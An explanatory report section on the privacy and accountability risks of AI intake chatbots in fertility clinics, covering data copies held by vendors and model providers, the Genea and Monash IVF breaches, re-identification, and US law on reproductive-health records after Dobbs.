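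*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sokol advises doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, other than that the AI made it. For an intake summary, one line would be enough, such as "Patient reports one miscarriage; intake chatbot recorded no pregnancies."

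The clinic and the developer should answer for faults that no single doctor could notice. A junior might correct one patient's pregnancy history without realising that the chatbot misreads "none that lasted" every time. Hundreds of US hospitals had a similar problem with a sepsis warning system, which they used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors could not have worked that out from seeing its alerts one patient at a time. Clinics therefore need to collect juniors' corrections and look for patterns.

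### Has anyone measured a shift of work?

No study appears to have measured whether intake chatbots move work onto junior doctors. The AMIE study describes an arrangement that could do so, but Brodeur and colleagues did not time the residents' checking or compare it with the residents' usual work. In the PreA trial, Tao and colleagues timed consultations and reading. They analysed subgroups by patients' characteristics, medical discipline and hospital, but not by doctors' seniority. The Geneva residents in the first DIAANA study thought the tool neither saved nor wasted time, but the researchers did not ask whether it had changed who did which tasks.

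To measure a shift, researchers could randomly assign whole clinic sessions to a chatbot or the usual intake, since juniors and seniors share the work within a session. They would record how long each doctor spends taking histories, reading and correcting summaries, following up unfinished chats and discussing cases. The health record's logs could show who opened, edited and signed each document, including after hours, and observers could time the conversations. The results might look like these invented figures:

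| Minutes of intake work per visit | Usual intake | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor | 12 | 15 |
| Senior doctor | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | 22 | 18 |

The clinic would save four minutes per visit, but the junior would work three minutes longer. A study that reported only the total time would not show the junior's extra work. Reporting only the junior's share of the time could make their workload seem to grow when it had shrunk. If the junior's time fell from 12 to 9 minutes and the senior's from 10 to 3, the junior's share would rise from 55% to 75%.

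The same trial could test which errors juniors catch and how well they learn to take histories. Researchers could compare each summary with a separate interview of the patient and count how many errors juniors and seniors had corrected. After six months, trainees from clinics with and without the chatbot could take histories from actors without AI help. For that comparison, researchers would need to assign whole clinics at random, because trainees who alternate between the two kinds of session would get practice in both.

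## Where fertility information goes after the chat

When a doctor corrects a chatbot's summary, the correction usually reaches only the clinic's record. The patient's original words may still be on her phone, on the servers of several companies and in a backup. This matters much more for a fertility patient than for someone with a sore knee, because she may have typed something she has never told anyone at home.

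### One answer and its copies

Suppose the chatbot asks the woman with the shared phone whether she has ever been pregnant, and she answers truthfully, "Once, in 2015. I had an abortion. My sister Anna came with me. My partner doesn't know." Her answer could end up in eight places. How long it stays in each depends on local rules and the clinic's contracts, so the times below are approximate.

| Place | Who can read it | How long it may stay | What tends to go wrong |
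|---|---|---|---|
| Her phone | Anyone who can unlock it | Until she clears the chat | Her partner opens the chat |
| Clinic's website | Web staff, and advertising companies if the page has trackers | Months or years | Nobody at the clinic knows the trackers are there |
| Chatbot vendor | Engineers, support staff and subcontractors | As long as the contract runs, sometimes longer | Hackers get in, or staff use real chats to fix faults |
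| Model provider's logs | Staff who investigate misuse | Often weeks, or longer if the contract allows it | The clinic deletes the chat and forgets the logs |
| Pre-visit summary | The clinician and anyone else who receives a copy | Until someone deletes every copy | A copy stays in an inbox or on a printer |
| Medical record | Clinicians, billing staff and anyone with her portal password | Years, often decades for fertility treatment | Staff look without good reason, or hackers copy the whole database |
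| Backups | Technical staff and hosting companies | Months or years after deletion | A restored backup brings back a deleted chat |
| Research copies | Researchers and their partner companies | Often indefinitely | Details identify her even without her name |

### What a chatbot adds to a paper form

On a paper form, the patient would have written "1" beside "number of abortions". She also told the chatbot that her partner doesn't know, and gave her sister's name, which is now in the fertility clinic's files without her sister's knowledge. The chatbot didn't ask for either detail, but open questions invite people to explain themselves, and an LLM can take in whatever they write.

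The chat also leaves a transcript as well as a summary. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor hears what the patient says and decides what to write down, which might be only "one termination, 2015". In the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians received both the summary and the full conversation, so the patient's exact words were still available after the chat.

A paper form may never leave the clinic, whereas a chatbot can involve a website host, the vendor, a cloud company and a model provider. If the clinic and each of these four companies had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be nearly five times the clinic's own:

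$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

Paper forms also carry risks. A receptionist can leave one on the desk, and a clinic that scans its forms still has a database to protect.

### Trackers on the clinic's website

Information can leave the website before the patient types anything. Many sites contain tracking pixels, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to an advertising or social media company. In October and November 2024, Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, scanned 50 health websites, including fertility and abortion services. *Your life, pixelated*, published by Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind in 2026, reports that 52% of the sites used a third-party pixel and that 77% of those did not mention it in their privacy policy.

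The regulator then inspected 12 of the sites more closely and found that all 12 had a pixel from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Some sites shared the result of a screening test, or which buttons visitors clicked to report symptoms in a questionnaire. Some also shared names or phone numbers in hashed form. Hashing turns a phone number into a code that is hard to reverse, but the same number always gives the same code, so Meta can hash its own users' numbers and look for a match. Some clinics were therefore mistaken when they told the regulator that their data was anonymous because it was hashed.

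This makes a chatbot's buttons riskier than typing. A pixel that records clicks could transmit that a visitor pressed "I'd rather discuss this in person", or "Yes" on a page whose address contains the word "abortion". It would not normally collect a typed message unless someone had set it to record text fields.

The best-documented fertility case is Monash IVF, Australia's second-largest provider. In June 2026, the Privacy Commissioner found that Monash had collected sensitive information through tracking pixels without consent, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner finds privacy breaches in third party tracking pixel investigation* (2026). The site had seven pixels, and the regulator ordered Monash to stop using them to collect sensitive information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Information Commissioner ordered Monash to cease collecting sensitive information*.

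According to *Tracking pixels, targeted advertising and compliance* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026), the pixels sent data on whether a visitor had started or submitted a form or booked an appointment. One also sent the full address of each page, the visitor's IP address and details of the device. The pixel companies then showed IVF advertisements to women aged 25–45 who had looked at IVF pages in the preceding days.

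Monash argued that it could not identify these women because it did not have their names. The Commissioner replied that singling someone out for different treatment is enough to identify her, even if the clinic never learns who she is. She also held Monash responsible for data on the pixel companies' servers, because it had chosen to install the pixels and could change their settings. Bloch and colleagues see this as a considerable expansion of the law, and the Commissioner has acknowledged that the decisions will probably go to appeal or review.

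In the Commissioner's view, a pop-up about cookies is not enough to make such tracking lawful. DLA Piper's *Australia pixel perfect the regulator addresses use of tracking pixels* (2026) explains that visitors can delete or block cookies but have much less control over pixels, so agreeing to cookies does not amount to agreeing to pixels.

Trackers can also accumulate on a website without the provider's knowledge. One health provider told the regulator it was surprised to learn that its site had any active pixels. It then found 50, which an outside web company had added over the years. A clinic that adds a chatbot to an existing website should therefore inspect the page for trackers rather than rely on what its staff remember. If the clinic keeps advertising pixels off the chat page, it loses only some information about how well its advertisements work.

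### The vendor and the model provider

The chatbot's vendor usually stores the conversation. Its engineers may read real chats to find out why the chatbot misread an answer, and its support staff may read them when a clinic complains. Cybersecurity Dive's report on a hack of the genetic-testing company Baylor Genetics describes medical-technology vendors as among the most vulnerable parts of healthcare. Regulators scrutinize them less than hospitals, yet they hold data from many providers. One successful attack on a chatbot vendor could expose patient data from every clinic that uses its chatbot.

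Many vendors do not run their own LLM. Their software sends the conversation to a model provider, whose model writes the next question. The model typically keeps no memory between requests, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. Suppose an infertility interview takes 22 turns and the patient mentions her abortion in the ninth. Her answer goes out with every request from the ninth to the 22nd, and once more when the model writes the summary:

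$$(22 - 9 + 1) + 1 = 15 \text{ copies}$$

If the provider logs each request, deleting the transcript from the vendor's database leaves all 15 of the provider's copies in place. Liu and colleagues warn in their infertility study that commercial LLM providers may store the data they process.

Some chatbots also write notes that the patient never sees. AMIE, for example, keeps a working file that let Brodeur and colleagues examine its reasoning turn by turn afterwards. Such notes are useful for finding out why a chatbot made a mistake, but a clinic that asks its vendor to delete "the chat" may not know they exist.

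If a provider also uses the chats to train a later model, that model may occasionally reproduce a distinctive passage. The risk for any one sentence is probably small, but removing a sentence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

### Summary, transcript and medical record

When a patient tells the chatbot about an abortion and adds "My partner doesn't know," that remark may be the most useful thing the patient typed. Without it, a doctor who sees only "one termination, 2015" might mention the abortion in front of the partner.

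The transcript is much less useful once the doctor has spoken to the patient alone, but it remains a privacy risk for as long as it exists. The clinic could delete it after the doctor confirms the history, but a patient harmed by a chatbot's mistake may need it to show what she typed, and record-keeping rules may require the clinic to keep it. Keeping it for a few months in separate storage, which staff must give a reason to open, is probably a better compromise than deleting it at once or attaching it to her record permanently.

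The summary may go into the medical record, which many people can open. Hospital systems generally log who has looked at a record, which discourages staff from looking out of curiosity, but the log does not help if someone uses the patient's own login. A couple who share a phone may well share the password to the clinic's online portal, and the partner who books their appointments could find the summary there.

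Deleting a chat from the live record does not remove it from backups. If a clinic keeps each backup for a year, a chat deleted in March could survive until the following March. A clinic that restores its systems from a backup after an attack may also bring the chat back without noticing, unless it keeps a list of deletions to repeat.

### The Genea breach

In February 2025, hackers stole a large number of patient records from Genea, which runs 19 fertility clinics in Australia and one in Thailand. They got in through Citrix, software that many organisations use for remote access, and no chatbot was involved. But the ordinary clinic files they took held much the same facts as an infertility chatbot would collect, so the theft is the best available guide to what a leak from one could mean for patients.

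#### What the hackers took

The hackers entered Genea's systems on 31 January and copied about 940 gigabytes of data two weeks later, on 14 February, according to a court order described in Kowatek's *Hackers publish sensitive patient data allegedly stolen from Australian IVF provider Genea*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. AMA's *Doctors warned of cyber security threats following IVF data breach* reports that Genea became aware of an intruder on 14 February.

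Much of the data came from BabySentry, Genea's patient management system, according to Information Age's *Stolen Genea IVF patient data hits dark web*. Corstorphan, in *Genea data breach*, gives the fullest list of what the hackers exposed:

- names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth
- Medicare and private health insurance details
- medical histories, diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions
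- health questionnaires that patients had filled in
- test results and notes from doctors and specialists
- appointment details, emergency contacts and next of kin

Not every patient had all of this information exposed. Genea found no evidence that the hackers had taken card or bank account details, according to Kidman in *IVF hack inquiry confirms details published on dark web*. That is some comfort, but patients can't replace an exposed medical history as they could a bank card.

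#### Publication on the dark web

Termite, a ransomware group, claimed responsibility and began publishing the data in late February on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through special software such as the Tor browser. AAP's *Hackers may have stolen IVF patients' personal data* reports that Genea confirmed within two weeks of the theft that the group appeared to have published its data. Genea also obtained a court injunction barring anyone from accessing, using or sharing the stolen files.

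Cross's *Genea Fertility cyber attack* reports that Termite published more of them despite the injunction and that the Australian Federal Police began an investigation. The injunction may have discouraged newspapers and others who obey Australian courts, but it could do little to stop an anonymous criminal group.

Dissent (2025), in *IVF provider Genea notifies patients about the cyberattack earlier this year*, disputes Genea's July assurance to patients that the data was "not readily searchable or accessible". Termite had put about 700 gigabytes online in a 50-part archive that anyone could download for free. It had also published a separate list of the file names, many of which appeared to contain patients' names in plain text. Anyone could search this list for a particular woman without downloading the archive, and finding her name would show that she had been a fertility patient.

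#### Five months before patients knew

On 19 February, five days after discovering the intruder, Genea announced on social media that it had detected suspicious activity. It soon listed the kinds of information in the affected systems, but it did not begin writing to patients individually about which of their details the hackers had taken until July, when it finished its investigation. One woman told reporters that her email came at 11pm on a Friday and that nobody would be available to answer questions until Monday. Genea has not disclosed how many patients the breach affected, citing the police investigation.

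Some delay was unavoidable. In Information Age's *Health and treatment data stolen in Monash IVF hack* (2026), an article about a later breach, Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 explains that investigators have to reconstruct which files the hackers copied, often from incomplete logs, and then find out whose data is in each file. Rushing this can do harm too, for example by sending one patient's details to another.

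Chat transcripts would make the work harder. A form has a box for the patient's name, but if a patient also names a sister in a chat answer, investigators would have to read the answer to find her. They would then have to decide whether to warn the sister, and warning her could reveal the patient's visit to a fertility clinic.

Patients who are waiting for details are also exposed to fraud. After the Genea breach, an official fact sheet advised Australian doctors to be especially careful with requests for health information by phone, email or fax. Doctors could call patients back on a known number or ask extra identifying questions, since a caller with stolen records could answer the usual ones.

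#### The complaint to the regulator

On 20 October 2025 a patient instructed the law firm Phi Finney McDonald to bring a representative complaint against Genea to the OAIC on behalf of everyone affected. SBS's *Victims of IVF provider data breach seek compensation* reports the allegations that Genea failed to take reasonable steps to protect the data, did not destroy information it no longer needed, and told patients too late. The complaint could lead to compensation.

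In August 2026 the firm's website still listed the complaint only as lodged, and no decision appears to have followed. In a comparable case, the law firm Maurice Blackburn launched a representative complaint in December 2022, after hackers stole customer data from the health insurer Medibank that October, The Market Online reported. In February 2026 the regulator still had to decide on the next steps, according to Maurice Blackburn. At that pace, Genea's patients would still be waiting in late 2028.

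### Have intake chatbots leaked?

No public report appears to describe a leak of patients' conversations from a clinic's intake chatbot in 2025 or 2026. This is only weakly reassuring, because few clinics outside China seem to use these chatbots, and breach notices tend to list the kinds of data lost without naming the software that collected it. If a chatbot had collected the questionnaires in Genea's files, patients might never have found out that it had.

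Hackers target fertility clinics. On 1 and 2 December 2026, Monash IVF discovered that hackers had broken into its systems too. They had copied health and treatment information for some patients, and possibly names, Medicare numbers and bank details. Monash had found no sign that anyone had published the data. It performs about 20,000 treatments a year, according to The Queenslander's *Monash IVF reveals hackers stole sensitive patient data* (2026). Neither that report nor Information Age's mentions a chatbot.

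In under two years, hackers stole patient data from Australia's second- and third-largest fertility providers. OAIC (2026) reports that data breaches across Australia, including large ones, continue to rise.

The Monash hackers tricked staff and exploited a weakness in a website. A chatbot gives attackers another piece of web software to probe, and its transcripts would help them deceive patients afterwards. Andrew Philp of the security company TrendAI names extortion and scams that quote real treatment details among the main dangers. A transcript that includes "my partner doesn't know" would show a blackmailer that the patient might pay.

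### Partners, donors and children

Fertility records are unusual because much of their information concerns people other than the patient. A woman may type her partner's semen analysis into a chat he doesn't know about. A donor's file can describe his parents' illnesses. The records may also include an embryo's genetic test results, before any child is born.

Isaac, who donated sperm through Genea, told SBS that the breach could affect both him and the children conceived from his sperm. Corstorphan quotes a former patient who was worried about genetic information that also concerned her family. These relatives could not have protected themselves by refusing to use a chatbot, and a clinic can't realistically ask all of them for consent.

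The records also last a long time. Many countries require clinics or public registers to keep donor information for decades, so that people conceived with donated eggs or sperm can later find out where they came from. CHOICE's *'What was stolen?'* describes a Sydney woman who had used donor eggs from Genea more than ten years before the breach. She had had no dealings with the company since asking it to dispose of her frozen eggs six years earlier, but the breach still affected her. She felt lucky that she had already told her child about the donor, because the information might now be public.

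Clinics have a good reason to keep a donor's identity for decades, but that reason does not apply to the rest of the file. Someone tracing a donor does not need to know that the recipient once had an abortion or who went with her. A clinic that stores donor records separately from chats and summaries can keep the donor records for 50 years and delete the rest much sooner.

### Which protections work

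#### Asking for less and hiding the rest

The surest way to protect fertility information is not to collect it. Instead of asking about abortions, the chatbot could ask about operations on the womb and leave past pregnancies to a private talk with the doctor. The summary would be less complete, and the doctor would spend a minute or two more on the history, but these are minor drawbacks for a clinic that already sees each patient alone. Patients may still volunteer information, so the chatbot should also ask them not to name anyone else.

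Another option is to collect the answer but store it in a restricted part of the record. This is difficult because other answers can reveal the restricted one. If the clinic hides the number and type of abortions but leaves the rest of Liu and colleagues' template visible, a patient's summary might still show one past pregnancy, no living children and no delivery, so any reader can tell that she lost or ended a pregnancy. An entry for an examination of tissue after an abortion would make this even clearer. The clinic would have to restrict the whole pregnancy history, and the doctor would need a clear notice that it exists.

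#### Keeping it for a shorter time

Short retention limits how much a hacker can take. Suppose a clinic interviews 2,000 new patients a year. If it keeps transcripts for ten years, one theft exposes 20,000 of them. If it deletes each after 30 days, the theft exposes about 164:

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{30}{365} \approx 164$$

That is a reduction of more than 99%, and it needs no new technology. It works only if the vendor and the model provider delete their copies on the same schedule. The clinic still has to keep the summaries in the medical record, so deletion mainly protects the sister's name and other details found only in the transcript.

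#### Contracts and models inside the hospital

A contract can bar the vendor and the model provider from training on patients' chats, and most clinics should insist on this. Because the companies could still store the chats, the contract also needs to set a deletion date for logs and backups, limit which employees may read chats, and cover every subcontractor. Even then, a clinic has few ways to check that a company has kept its promises, and hackers could still steal the chats. The clinic also shouldn't expect a contract to shift the blame, since the Commissioner held Monash responsible for data on other companies' servers.

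Liu and colleagues suggest running an open model on the hospital's own computers so that chats don't go to a model provider. This is technically feasible, since Qwen3-14B took histories on a laptop, and a hospital could buy better hardware and run a larger model.

Running the model in-house removes the provider's 15 copies, but it leaves the hospital to protect everything itself. The Genea hackers took data from the clinic's own patient management system. A large hospital with a competent security team would probably benefit from running the model in-house. A small fertility clinic might be safer with a specialist vendor under a strict contract, because it would struggle to maintain and secure the model itself.

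#### Removing names

In the AMIE study, the hospital temporarily kept the research transcripts in its own secure cloud storage. A staff member reviewed every transcript by hand and removed identifying details, and a second person checked the results before the hospital sent anything to Google for analysis. The second person, Adam Rodman, worked for both the hospital and Google Research, so the check was not fully independent of the company receiving the data. Brodeur and colleagues describe data security only for the transcripts. They do not say what the servers running Google's model kept during the live chats, when the patients' words still included any names they had typed.

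Two manual checks are manageable for 100 chats but expensive for a busy clinic. If each check took ten minutes, a provider with as many chats as Monash has treatments would need about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time employees:

$$20{,}000 \times 2 \times \tfrac{10}{60} \approx 6{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

Software could do most of this work, but someone would still have to check samples, because a single missed name can identify a patient.

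The hospital followed the Safe Harbor method of HIPAA, the US federal law whose Privacy Rule governs how clinics, insurers and their contractors use and disclose patient information. Safe Harbor requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, street addresses and exact dates. In the example, the name "Anna" would have to be removed, but the year 2015, the abortion and the fact that her partner doesn't know could stay.

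These details can identify someone to a person who already knows her. Suppose a research file covers 5,000 other fertility patients, and the partner gets hold of it. He knows that she is 36, that they have been trying for two years, that she has had her appendix out, and that her anti-Müllerian hormone level was 1.9, because they read the laboratory report together. Suppose these facts apply to one patient in 12, one in 4, one in 12 and one in 20. If they are independent of one another, the expected number of other patients who match all four is:

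$$5{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{20} \approx 0.4$$

There is then about a 65% chance that nobody else in the file matches. He finds one record and learns of the abortion from it. The fractions are invented, but a 22-item infertility history contains many more facts to match than these four. A typical AMIE patient, with a single urgent complaint, would probably be harder to pick out.

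Researchers can make such matching less reliable by storing less precise facts. If the file gave her age only within a five-year band, and her hormone level only as low, normal or high, with half of all patients in the same group as her, about 22 other patients would match:

$$5{,}000 \times \tfrac{5}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 22$$

The partner could no longer tell which record was hers, but the file would be less useful for fertility research, which often depends on exact ages and hormone levels. If researchers need that precision, the hospital can keep the file on its own computers and let approved researchers analyse it there but not copy it.

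## What the law lets others do with reproductive-health information

HIPAA's rules on removing names apply only to organisations that HIPAA covers, which excludes many companies that hold fertility information. In the United States, the same answer about an abortion can have detailed federal protection or very little, depending on who runs the chatbot.

### The same chat inside and outside HIPAA

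HIPAA covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and healthcare providers that send certain information electronically, mainly to bill insurers. It also covers contractors, called business associates, that handle patient information for them. If a fertility clinic hires a vendor to run its chatbot, HIPAA applies to the clinic, the vendor, and any cloud company or model provider that handles the chats for the vendor.

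If the patient types the same history into a period tracker or a general chatbot she chose herself, HIPAA does not apply to the company behind it. If she shows the conversation to her doctor, HIPAA protects the copy in the clinic's record but not the one on the company's servers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can still act against companies that mislead their users. In 2023 the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information without permission.

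| | Clinic's chatbot | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal law | HIPAA | Consumer protection law |
| Advertising | Needs the patient's written authorisation | Depends on the company's promises and on state law |
| Requests from police | HIPAA limits when the clinic may answer | Only the general rules on warrants and subpoenas apply |
| Patient's right to a copy | Yes | Depends on state law |

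HIPAA may not cover a clinic that takes only private payments and never bills an insurer electronically. Many Americans pay for IVF themselves, so a small fertility practice could be exempt, although most clinics bill an insurer for something.

Information can also leave HIPAA's protection at the patient's request. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a new federal rule gives clinics 15 days instead of 30 to answer requests for records and provides for free transfers to health apps. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and clinics must comply by about mid-July. Faster access will help a patient who wants a second opinion on her IVF results, but once a consumer app has her record, HIPAA no longer covers that copy.

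#### What the clinic's contractor may do

A chatbot vendor may use patients' answers to provide the service the clinic hired it for, and to some extent for its own administration and legal duties. It may not sell identifiable answers or use them for advertising unless the patient authorises it in writing.

The law is less clear on whether a vendor may use patients' chats for training. A vendor that uses a clinic's chats to improve that clinic's own chatbot can argue that the training is part of the service. Training a general product on identifiable chats is much harder to justify. However, if the contract lets the vendor remove identifying details by one of HIPAA's methods, HIPAA doesn't cover the resulting data, and the vendor may train on it or sell it. A clinic that objects to these uses has to forbid them in the contract.

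The vendor can also receive a warrant or court order directly. Unless the contract requires the vendor to tell the clinic first, the clinic may learn about the demand only after the vendor has answered it.

### When a clinic may give records to police or courts

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the Privacy Rule, explains that the rule permits certain disclosures to police but does not require them. Whether a clinic must hand over a record usually depends on another law, such as the one that makes a judge's order binding.

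| Who asks | What HIPAA allows |
|---|---|
| A judge, by order or warrant | The clinic may disclose what the order covers and nothing more |
| A grand jury, by subpoena | The clinic may disclose what the subpoena demands |
| A lawyer in a lawsuit, by subpoena without a judge's order | The clinic first needs assurance that the lawyer tried to notify the patient or sought a protective order |
| An agency, by a formal written demand | The information must be relevant and the demand specific, and data without names must not be enough |
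| A police officer, by phone or in person | Generally nothing, apart from narrow exceptions such as basic details to locate a suspect |
| Child protection staff investigating abuse | The clinic may report abuse and answer requests that the law authorises |

HIPAA also limits what staff can volunteer. If a nurse suspects that a patient ended her own pregnancy, HHS says the nurse may tell the police only if another law requires a report.

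*Purl v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, a court judgment reproduced by FindLaw, describes such requests to a small practice. Carmen Purl's walk-in clinic in Texas, with about 18 staff besides her, received 10 to 12 a year from the state's child protection agency. The agency demanded the child's entire, unredacted record each time. If a clinic attaches chatbot transcripts to its records, a request like this would cover them too.

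Purl's clinic typically recorded a female patient's last period, number of pregnancies and number of live births. A fertility chatbot collects the same information and may also collect the patient's explanation if her numbers of pregnancies and live births differ.

### The 2024 rule on reproductive health care

In June 2022, the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* allowed states to ban abortion. HHS feared that prosecutors would use medical records against patients who had travelled for a legal abortion and the people who had helped them, so it issued new privacy protections in the *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024).

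The rule barred clinics, insurers and their contractors from using or disclosing patient information to investigate or punish anyone for the "mere act" of seeking, obtaining, providing or facilitating reproductive health care. It also barred them from identifying a person for those purposes. HHS defined reproductive health care to include fertility treatment and contraception as well as abortion.

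The prohibition protected only lawful care. An abortion counted as lawful if it was legal in the state where it took place, so a Texan who had one in New Mexico was protected. If a different clinic had provided the care, the clinic holding the record had to presume that the care was lawful unless it knew otherwise or the requester supplied substantial evidence that it was not.

This presumption could have worked badly with chatbots. HHS's example of a clinic knowing otherwise was a patient telling her doctor that an unlicensed person provided her care. A patient who told a chatbot that a friend had got her the pills might lose the presumption, which she would keep if she gave only a number on a paper form.

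HHS enforced the prohibition by requiring an attestation, a signed statement that the person requesting a record did not want it for a prohibited purpose. Clinics had to obtain one when a request that might involve reproductive health care came from the police, a court case, a health oversight agency or a coroner. Anyone who lied to get a record risked criminal penalties. The requirement could not stop a determined prosecutor, but receptionists could cite it to refuse an informal request.

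### Purl v. HHS

Clinics had to comply with the rule from 23 December 2024. Purl and the attorneys general of Missouri, Tennessee and Texas challenged it in four lawsuits, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Purl's HIPAA Ruling Rolls Back Essential Reproductive Privacy Protections Nationwide*. The day before the deadline, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of the federal court in northern Texas exempted Purl's clinic. On 18 June 2025, he vacated most of the rule nationwide.

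Kacsmaryk gave three reasons:

1. Congress wrote that nothing in HIPAA may limit state laws on reporting child abuse or on public health investigations. He found that the rule did so, because it made doctors work through difficult legal questions before they could disclose.
2. HHS had redefined "person" to mean someone born alive, and had narrowed "public health". He held that HHS had no authority to do either.
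3. Abortion is a question of such political importance that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it regulates in this area. Lawyers call this the major-questions doctrine.

HHS had argued that its rule did not affect child-abuse reports. Kacsmaryk countered with HHS's own explanation of the rule, which barred reporting a parent for abuse solely because the parent had sought reproductive health care for a child. The two positions were inconsistent, but HHS could have fixed that without abandoning the rest of the rule.

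Kacsmaryk's broader reasoning is more open to dispute. *Texas court frees nation's doctors*, by Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented Purl, quotes his view that HIPAA gives HHS "no authority to distinguish between types of health information". Yet the Privacy Rule has given a therapist's private notes extra protection since 2000. The case was also never fully contested. After the change of administration, HHS told the court that its new leadership was reviewing the rule and stopped defending it on the merits, so Kacsmaryk relied on HHS's earlier arguments.

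The judge left in place the requirement that clinics update their privacy notices by 16 February 2026 to cover records of treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

#### After the ruling

HHS did not appeal the ruling. The cities of Columbus and Madison and Doctors for America tried to defend the rule in HHS's place but gave up, and the appeals court dismissed their case on 10 September 2025, making the ruling final, according to Leloudis (2025), in *Final Update on the 2024 HIPAA Final Rule Regarding Reproductive Health*. Leloudis adds that the vacated text could still be found in the published regulations, which could mislead clinics. A chatbot privacy notice copied from a 2024 template may promise patients a protection that no longer exists.

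No replacement appears to have followed by early December 2026. *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reviewed HHS's plans in July and listed no replacement. The rule that HHS published on 19 November 2026 has other aims. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, HHS said the rule promotes sharing information to coordinate care.

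More sharing could make reproductive information harder to contain. HIPAA normally requires clinics to disclose only the minimum necessary. The new rule, as proposed in 2021, would add an exception for coordinating care, according to *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. The proposal would also let clinics disclose information to prevent a "reasonably foreseeable" threat, while the existing rule requires an imminent one. Clinics need to check how much of this wording the final rule kept before they decide which staff and partners can open a chat transcript.

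### What states add

#### Washington's My Health My Data Act

HIPAA sets a minimum, and states may protect health information more strictly. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 mainly covers consumer apps that HIPAA does not. A company needs a person's consent to collect health data beyond what it needs to provide the service she asked for, and separate consent to share it. To sell the data, it needs her signed authorisation. If she asks the company to delete her data, it must pass the request on to its contractors and remove the data from backups within six months. People can also sue companies that break the law.

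The act exempts information that HIPAA already protects, so it would not cover most transcripts from a clinic's own chatbot. It would cover a fertility app with users in Washington, and possibly the data that a clinic's website collects before a visitor becomes a patient. The act limits what a company can choose to do with data, but it does not override a valid warrant.

#### Shield laws

Shield laws protect people who provide, obtain or help with abortions that are legal in the state that passed the law. By 2025, 18 states and Washington, DC, had one. The details vary, but these laws commonly bar local courts and officials from helping with another state's investigation. Several also bar clinics from handing over related records. These laws don't conflict with HIPAA, because HIPAA permits the disclosures they prohibit but doesn't require them.

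Records can also cross state lines without a subpoena. US clinics increasingly exchange records through national networks. Fenwick reports that one of these, a federal network called TEFCA, has carried more than a billion records. If a patient has an abortion in another state, her doctor at home may receive the record automatically. California therefore requires companies that store health records to be able to separate information on abortion and contraception and keep it from leaving the state. Maryland also restricts the exchange of abortion data.

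Such networks also depend on members telling the truth. In March 2026 a federal court permanently barred GuardDog Telehealth from requesting records through two of these networks. The company had allegedly obtained thousands of patients' records by falsely claiming to be treating them.

#### States that refuse each other's orders

Shield laws bring states into conflict. In February 2025 a Texas judge ordered Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, to pay more than $100,000 for prescribing abortion pills to a Texan by telehealth. A county clerk in New York refused to register the judgment. Louisiana had charged Carpenter with a crime, and New York's governor refused to extradite her.

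The Supreme Court may settle the question. *Three States Try Express Lane to Supreme Court Over ‘Shield’ Laws* (Henderson, 2026) reports that three states took complaints over shield laws directly to the court around the start of October 2026. *Florida AG Claims OBGYN Violated Abortion Ban* (Henderson, 2026) reports that 18 more states had asked the court to restrict abortion pills by the end of November. The complaints target access to the pills, so the court could rule for these states without changing the protection of medical records. A broader ruling could weaken both access to the pills and the protection of records.

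### Records and messages in real investigations

US prosecutors have filed more than 900 cases over pregnancy-related crimes since *Dobbs*, or at least four a week, according to a report covered by Walker (*Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs*, 2026). Most of the charges rest on laws that legislators never meant to apply to pregnancy.

Pregnancy Justice, an advocacy group, studied 210 prosecutions from the first year after *Dobbs*, most of which alleged drug use rather than abortion. In more than half of the 210 cases, someone had obtained or disclosed information in a medical setting.

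Five well-documented cases, some from before *Dobbs*, show where the information came from:

| Case | Information used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Purvi Patel, Indiana, 2013 | A hospital doctor alerted police; prosecutors used her texts about ordering pills | 20-year sentence; an appeals court overturned the main conviction in 2016 |
| Latice Fisher, Mississippi, 2017 | Searches for abortion pills on her phone | Murder charge, later dropped |
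| Lizelle Gonzalez, Texas, 2022 | Hospital staff passed on information, according to her lawsuit | Murder charge, dropped within days |
| Jessica and Celeste Burgess, Nebraska, 2022 | Facebook messages between mother and daughter, which police got from Meta with a warrant | Two years in prison for the mother, 90 days in jail for the daughter |
| Brittany Watts, Ohio, 2023 | A nurse called the police after her miscarriage | A grand jury declined to indict her |

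In three of the five cases, someone at a hospital raised the first alarm. Controls on who can read a transcript may therefore protect patients more than encryption does. A medical record can show that a pregnancy ended, but the Burgesses' messages mattered because they also showed what the Burgesses had intended.

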